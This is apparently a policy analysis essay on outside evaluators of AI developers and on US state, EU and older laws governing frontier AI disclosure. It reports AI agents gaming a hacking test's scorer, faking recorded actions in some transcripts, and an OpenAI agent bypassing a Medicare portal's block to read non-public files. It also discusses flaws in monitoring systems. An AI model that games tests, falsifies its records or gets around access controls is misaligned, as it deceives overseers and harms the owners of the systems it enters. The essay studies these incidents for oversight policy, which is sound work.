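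From these they established that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board had joined the attack. The agents seemed to want to learn how the automated scorer of their hacking test worked, more than to steal the answers. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. Investigators of a human decision can rarely read what everyone involved was thinking at the time, but these investigators had a written version of it for each agent. It was not entirely reliable, because in about 7 per cent of the transcripts the agents had faked some of the recorded actions. (This is awkward for Apollo's third claim, since an evaluator who relies on records of internal use needs to know that the models have not tampered with them.)

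The extra visits improved the report considerably. On the last one, the investigators learned that a word they had taken for a phase of a project was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. They still could not read everything, so they left most of the reading to AI systems. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the AI systems' results were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

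OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions, all about the agents or the test they were taking. The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned repairs were adequate. It also excluded earlier incidents during training, although OpenAI had said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation would include the causes and could take weeks or months. The investigators could therefore establish what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI had broken any promise about how it would supervise them.

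METR wrote with unusual openness that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this had affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, though it stood by its conclusions. Any investigator that can enter only by invitation will face the same pressure.

### Bank examiners and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Amodei cited banking as a precedent. American regulators have long stationed examiners at the largest banks year-round. The examiners can demand almost any record, including board minutes, and can order a bank to fix problems they find. Their findings are confidential, and a bank may not publish even favorable ones. Confidentiality makes bankers more willing to be frank and avoids starting a run on a bank that could still be saved.

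Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, the day after depositors withdrew about $42 billion. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified many of the bank's weaknesses. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks had. Supervisors had started to prepare an informal enforcement action, called a memorandum of understanding, to press the bank to improve, but they had not delivered it after more than seven months.

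In 2022 the bank's models showed that it was taking more interest-rate risk than its own limits allowed. Managers then changed an assumption about how long depositors would keep their money in the bank, which made the risk look smaller without reducing it. This resembles the quiet redefinition of T. Examiners with access to the models could see the change. Depositors, who had the strongest reason to care, knew nothing about it or about the 31 findings.

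In the inequality p × L > G, the supervisors had already proved the problems, so p was high, but they imposed so little that L stayed low. METR's position at Anthropic is almost the reverse of a bank examiner's. It can publish its conclusions but cannot order the company to do anything, so any penalty has to come from customers, investors, staff or a government that reads the report. If an evaluator found that a developer was training past T without safeguards S, it would need either the right to say so publicly within days or a regulator able to act on a confidential warning. (Some laws are beginning to require outside audits.)

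Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison with banks works against Anthropic. Large banks have teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of experience, whereas six people will struggle to keep up with the documents. A small team can still check a specific promise if it knows where to look, but it is much less able to confirm that nothing is wrong anywhere in the company.

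### Who chooses, who pays and who hears the discussion

Developers choose their own evaluators. They have a legitimate reason to be careful, since an evaluator might pass secrets to a competitor or fail to protect them. The evaluator METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But a company that can choose will tend to avoid the evaluators it fears most. Banks have occasionally chosen their regulators in a similar way. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed the legal form of its bank to move it under an agency with a reputation for leniency. Congress abolished that agency after the financial crisis. A government could prevent AI developers from avoiding the evaluators they fear by assigning evaluators to them, or by letting each developer reject only a few names from a list.

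Money is a more manageable problem. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, and says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It did accept about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the Hugging Face inquiry, because it needed them to read the transcripts. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He also thinks its agreement looks like contract work, since OpenAI's researchers are the main audience. Such work may be useful to OpenAI, but outsiders should give it less weight than an assessment by an organisation with nothing to sell.

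Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for months may also come to share their outlook. In 2012 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner it had assigned to Goldman Sachs. She had secretly recorded meetings and said that her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about the bank, which they denied. Rotating evaluators and admitting several organisations would reduce this risk but lose some expertise.

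None of these arrangements clearly lets evaluators attend the meetings where executives make decisions. Even the Forum, in its letter, asks for systems, data, conversations with staff and the right to speak to the board, but does not mention hearing the board's discussions. An evaluator with the same access as a risk assessment team could probably detect a weak test for T or a change in how staff interpret it, and might also discover that training had continued without S. If the chief executive had allowed this in a private conversation, the evaluator could learn why only by interviewing those involved.

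How much others can rely on an evaluator also depends on what it may disclose about the limits on its work. For a pilot study of OpenAI's monitoring system that ended on 11 August, METR and Redwood had to work under escort and gave the company a 61-page private report. They could publish only a broad summary and had no right to disclose what OpenAI had removed, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the main flaws, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes. In the November report on Anthropic, METR could say that redactions had removed most of the important evidence, and it included a table of what it could and could not discuss. METR published that report a week after the work ended, compared with nine weeks for its report on four developers. A rival deciding whether to keep pacing would need findings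 about as quickly as METR published those on Anthropic.

A rival would still have to trust METR, and a foreign government might suspect any American organisation of protecting American companies. A second evaluator with the same access and no ties to the first could help, particularly if both were free to disagree in public. The developer could also keep the evidence it redacts and publish a hash of it. Someone with the power to demand the files could later check whether the evaluator had read the evidence fairly, and an evaluator who expected such a check would have more reason to be careful.

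## What does the law make developers disclose, and to whom?

METR's staff work inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. A law can require developers to give such access, and can penalize them for breaking promises that would otherwise be voluntary. By December 2026 California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had passed such laws for frontier developers, while Congress was still debating a national one. None of these laws requires developers to publish their internal deliberations, but several give officials, auditors or courts a way to see them.

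### How California makes developers follow their own rules

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall on large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, protects unreleased model weights, and reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only a few kinds of incident, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

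The developer must also "comply with" what it has written. If it doesn't, the state's attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million per violation. California can therefore enforce a voluntary promise without deciding for itself what is safe. For example, a developer's framework might say that it will not train past capability level T until safeguards S are in place. Breaking that commitment is now illegal, whereas before 2026 the developer risked little more than embarrassment.

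However, the California Legislature let developers decide what to promise, as the Seoul commitments did. A developer can also change its framework, and if the change is material, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. This makes quiet redefinitions of the kind Zhu found riskier than they were, although the developer doesn't have to list its changes and first judges which ones are material. Read literally, SB 53 might even let a developer drop a limit, train past it the next day and tell the public four weeks later. A court might not accept this, but the text does not clearly forbid it.

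SB 53 bears on a company's reasoning mainly through its ban on false statements. A developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, and a large developer must not make one about whether it is following its framework. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. To argue about good faith, both sides would need evidence of what the company knew at the time, such as test results, drafts and messages. A developer can therefore keep its deliberations private until the attorney general has grounds to sue, but perhaps not afterwards.

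### Reports that only officials read

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It doesn't have to publish this for a model it uses only internally, but it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and only officials who need the information may see them. Officials may therefore learn about a model before its release, but rivals deciding whether to keep pacing will not.

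Developers must also tell the office about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office can pass incident reports to legislators, the governor or the federal government. From January 2027, it must also produce a yearly report on the combined incidents, with names removed.

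A developer may redact its published documents as needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The full version is somewhat like a sealed record, but the developer does not have to publish a hash of it, so it would be harder to show that nobody had changed it.

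SB 53 also protects some employees who report their employer. A developer cannot use a contract or policy to stop them from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company that the developer has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports, update the person who made the report every month and inform their directors every quarter.

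SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another role who notices a breach has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also does not protect employees who go to journalists, although that is how the public learned about OpenAI's secret exit agreements and the computing power its superalignment team never received.

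SB 53 also has a gap for government work. It does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. A classified project inside a company could therefore fall outside much of the law.

### What New York, Illinois and Europe add

The other two states copied most of California's definitions and duties. The EU wrote its law earlier and relies more on a regulator.

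| Law | When it applies | What it reaches | Who receives the information | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Mostly conduct; reasons when a developer changes its framework or defends a statement | The public gets frameworks and summaries; a state office gets incident reports and internal risk summaries | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | The same, plus anything its new office adds by regulation | The public, and an office in the state's financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
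| Illinois, SB 315 | Partly from January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Conduct, and the reasons for departing from the rules | An auditor sees the full records; the public and the state get a redacted report | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | Both | The EU's AI Office gets full reports; the public gets summaries at most | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

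The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, is close to California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The period starts when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if it isn't certain. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final law omits outside audits and whistleblower protection. But the amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lets the new office write further reporting rules and charges large developers for the office's running costs.

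Illinois went further in July 2026, becoming the first state to require independent audits (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. A draft of California's SB 53, analysed by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have required annual audits from 2030, a delay meant to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, but the final law requires none. Illinois will give employees whistleblower protection in 2027, a year before its audits begin (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

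The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in an engrossed version from before the governor signed it, requires a large developer to hire an auditor with AI safety experience each year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the developer can require it to read them on site and forbid it to take notes. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied and explain any material deviation "and its rationale". Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

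If a chief executive let training continue past T without S, the auditor would therefore have to report that this happened and why. But if the framework allowed exceptions in an emergency, the decision might not count as a deviation, and the auditor would not have to explain it. Even the attorney general is entitled only to a redacted copy, on request, and the developer chooses what to remove.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the regulator more. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must assess and reduce these risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. They can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and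 security, and Meta refused. (Meta still has to obey the Act but must show in some other way that it does.)

Under the Code, a developer gives the AI Office its unredacted framework and a report on each model. In the report, the developer has to justify why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, state what would make that judgement wrong, and describe how it decided to go ahead. This comes closer to disclosing an internal decision than anything in the American laws. The public gets only a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The Commission can demand further documents and test a model itself. EU law also protects employees who report breaches of the Act, and in some circumstances those who go public, for instance if the authorities have failed to respond.

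The EU has delegated inspection to a public regulator. Developers' staff may still be less frank in writing than in discussion, but they have less to fear from a regulator that keeps what it reads confidential than from a newspaper, and the regulator can ask about anything that looks too polished.

### Older laws that can reach a broken promise

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, including broken promises to customers. It has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices, but not that the company meant to deceive them. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of breaking its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion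 for violating that order. A broken promise in a safety framework would be harder to act against, because the developer could argue that people choose a chatbot for its price and quality and never read the framework.

In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters an industry-wide inquiry that included Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC can compel companies to produce documents and answer written questions before it accuses them of anything. It normally keeps the material confidential, so unless the agency sued or published a report, the public would probably not learn what the companies had decided or why.

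Securities law protects investors. When a company first sells shares to the public, buyers can recover losses caused by important false statements in its registration documents, usually without proving that the company intended to mislead. For most later statements, investors have to prove intent or recklessness. Alphabet and Meta already have public shareholders, and any developer that lists its shares takes on the same duties.

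Boeing's case shows how internal knowledge can make a public statement unlawful. After a 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, Boeing said the aircraft was as safe as any that had ever flown, although an internal review had already found a safety problem with its flight-control software. In 2022 the company paid $200 million to settle charges that it had misled investors, without admitting wrongdoing. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that even a company that states an opinion may be liable if it omits important facts about how it formed that opinion. A developer that told investors it believed its safeguards were adequate, without mentioning that nobody had tested them, could face such a claim. But courts often dismiss lawsuits over vague statements such as "safety is our priority", which gives companies another reason to be vague.

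Lawsuits and investigations can also force a company to produce its records, as Musk's case against OpenAI did. Congress has this power too and may soon use it more. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and that their oversight plans include how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Senator Ed Markey joked about how many subpoenas they would issue. Companies can usually withhold confidential requests for legal advice, so a developer that consults its lawyers on every hard decision can keep part of the record private.

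### Congress and the state laws

A federal law could strengthen these duties or replace them with weaker ones. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to put a ban in the defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, but not how people use them. In return, licensed organisations would audit large developers every six months.

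Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a draft bill that would give auditors full access to company records, staff and systems, and set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Both provisions were stronger than those in any of the state laws. Unions and consumer groups still rejected the draft, partly because it would preempt state laws.

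The sponsors then split up the draft. They put its safety rules in the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July with Trahan among the cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill without Obernolte's agreement. Lau and colleagues say her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require disclosure and audits when a developer uses AI to build new AI with little human involvement.

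If federal law sets a minimum, Illinois can keep and enforce any stricter duties, but a federal maximum would leave developers with one set of duties that Congress could allow to expire. A Senate draft by Marsha Blackburn would override state laws only where they conflict with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

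### Would OpenAI have had to warn Australia sooner?

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's national health insurer, blocked an OpenAI agent from some information while it was researching public spending on medicine. The agent got around the block and read non-public files. OpenAI found the intrusion only when it reviewed billions of old runs after the attack on Hugging Face. Its security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, and OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the intrusion.

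The harm was small. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. The small harm matters legally because the American laws define incidents mainly by their consequences. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident has to involve one of the following:

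- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. (Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.)

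The Medicare intrusion does not seem to fit any of these. Nobody was hurt, and although the agent got past Medicare's controls, there is no sign that it deceived OpenAI. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their 72-hour limits would not have applied even if their laws had been in force. If the incident had qualified, then counting from 12 August, OpenAI would have had until 27 August to report it in California and until 15 August under the other two laws. But the report would have gone to an American state office with no duty to tell Australia.

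The EU's rules come closest to requiring OpenAI to disclose the breach. The Code of Practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach caused by their model, including a cyberattack, so the report would have been due by 17 August. OpenAI could argue that the breach was not serious and that the model was not on the European market. Even if that argument failed, the report would have gone to EU regulators rather than to other developers.

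Australian law did not fill the gap either. Its main data breach rules require the organisation that holds personal information to notify others of a breach, but Services Australia, which runs Medicare, did not know that anyone had broken in. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

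None of these laws, therefore, would clearly have required earlier notice to anyone, and none would have required notice to Australia. A better rule would require a developer to tell both the system's owner and a regulator whenever its agent enters someone else's system without permission, however little damage the agent does. When an agent ignores a refusal, that is evidence about how well its developer controls it, even if the agent obtains only statistics.

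A shorter deadline would also not have shortened the first eight weeks, because each of these periods begins when the developer learns of the incident. The American laws do not specify how hard a developer has to look for incidents, and looking can be expensive. The week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for other incidents. It has notified more than 100 organisations.

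Kwon said that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and had learned to give notice even with partial information. The company now promises to notify affected parties immediately, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). This promise is also voluntary, but OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome a mandatory reporting scheme, which the Australian government is considering.

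Notifying a government helps only if officials read the notice and act on it. According to emails and messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI wrote to an inbox for public tips, and nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Staff took the portal offline five days after the email arrived, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident after nine days. A Services Australia official also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Governments may have their own reasons to keep an incident quiet, so confidential reporting works better if a legislature can later see what officials received. These messages were released in November after a senator requested them.

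### Can a developer comply on paper?

A law that punishes companies for breaking their promises gives them a reason to promise less. A developer's lawyers might advise it to replace "we will not train past T without S" with "we will consider appropriate safeguards", which is almost impossible to break. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. It gave other reasons, and the timing does not show that the law played any part, but a legally binding promise to pause would have been a larger risk than a voluntary one.

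Supporters of these laws can reply that the developer must make the weaker promise publicly and justify it, so customers, investors and legislators can see what it has given up. This helps only if those groups care enough to respond. A regulator that can reject an empty framework is a stronger remedy. The EU comes closest to having one, because the AI Office can tell a developer that its measures do not satisfy the Act. Illinois's auditors can say whether a developer followed its framework but cannot demand a better one.

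The American penalties are also very small. In the earlier example, a breach was worth $1 billion to the developer, so a $1 million fine would not deter it even if proof were certain. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, the fine is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The attorney general might be able to count one long breach as many violations, but SB 53 does not explain how to count them. The federal draft's daily fines could reach $180 million for a 180-day breach. In Europe, a developer with sales of $20 billion could be fined $600 million, still less than the gain in the example.

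A developer that lies about its safeguards risks more than the fine. A court's finding that it lied could help investors and customers sue, and the evidence might persuade legislators to impose stricter rules. SB 53 also leaves other laws in force. These consequences are uncertain and may come years later, so they probably deter a developer that expects to still need investors' trust by then more than one that expects to have won the AI race.

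Officials may also lack the expertise to understand what they receive. An emergency agency can record that a developer has sent a summary but may be unable to tell whether the test behind it was any good. In California, nobody outside the government can check the summary either. New York can use developers' fees to hire specialists, while Illinois relies on auditors. The federal draft would give $300 million over three years to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Any of these bodies would have to compete for staff with the companies they oversee, which can usually pay far more.
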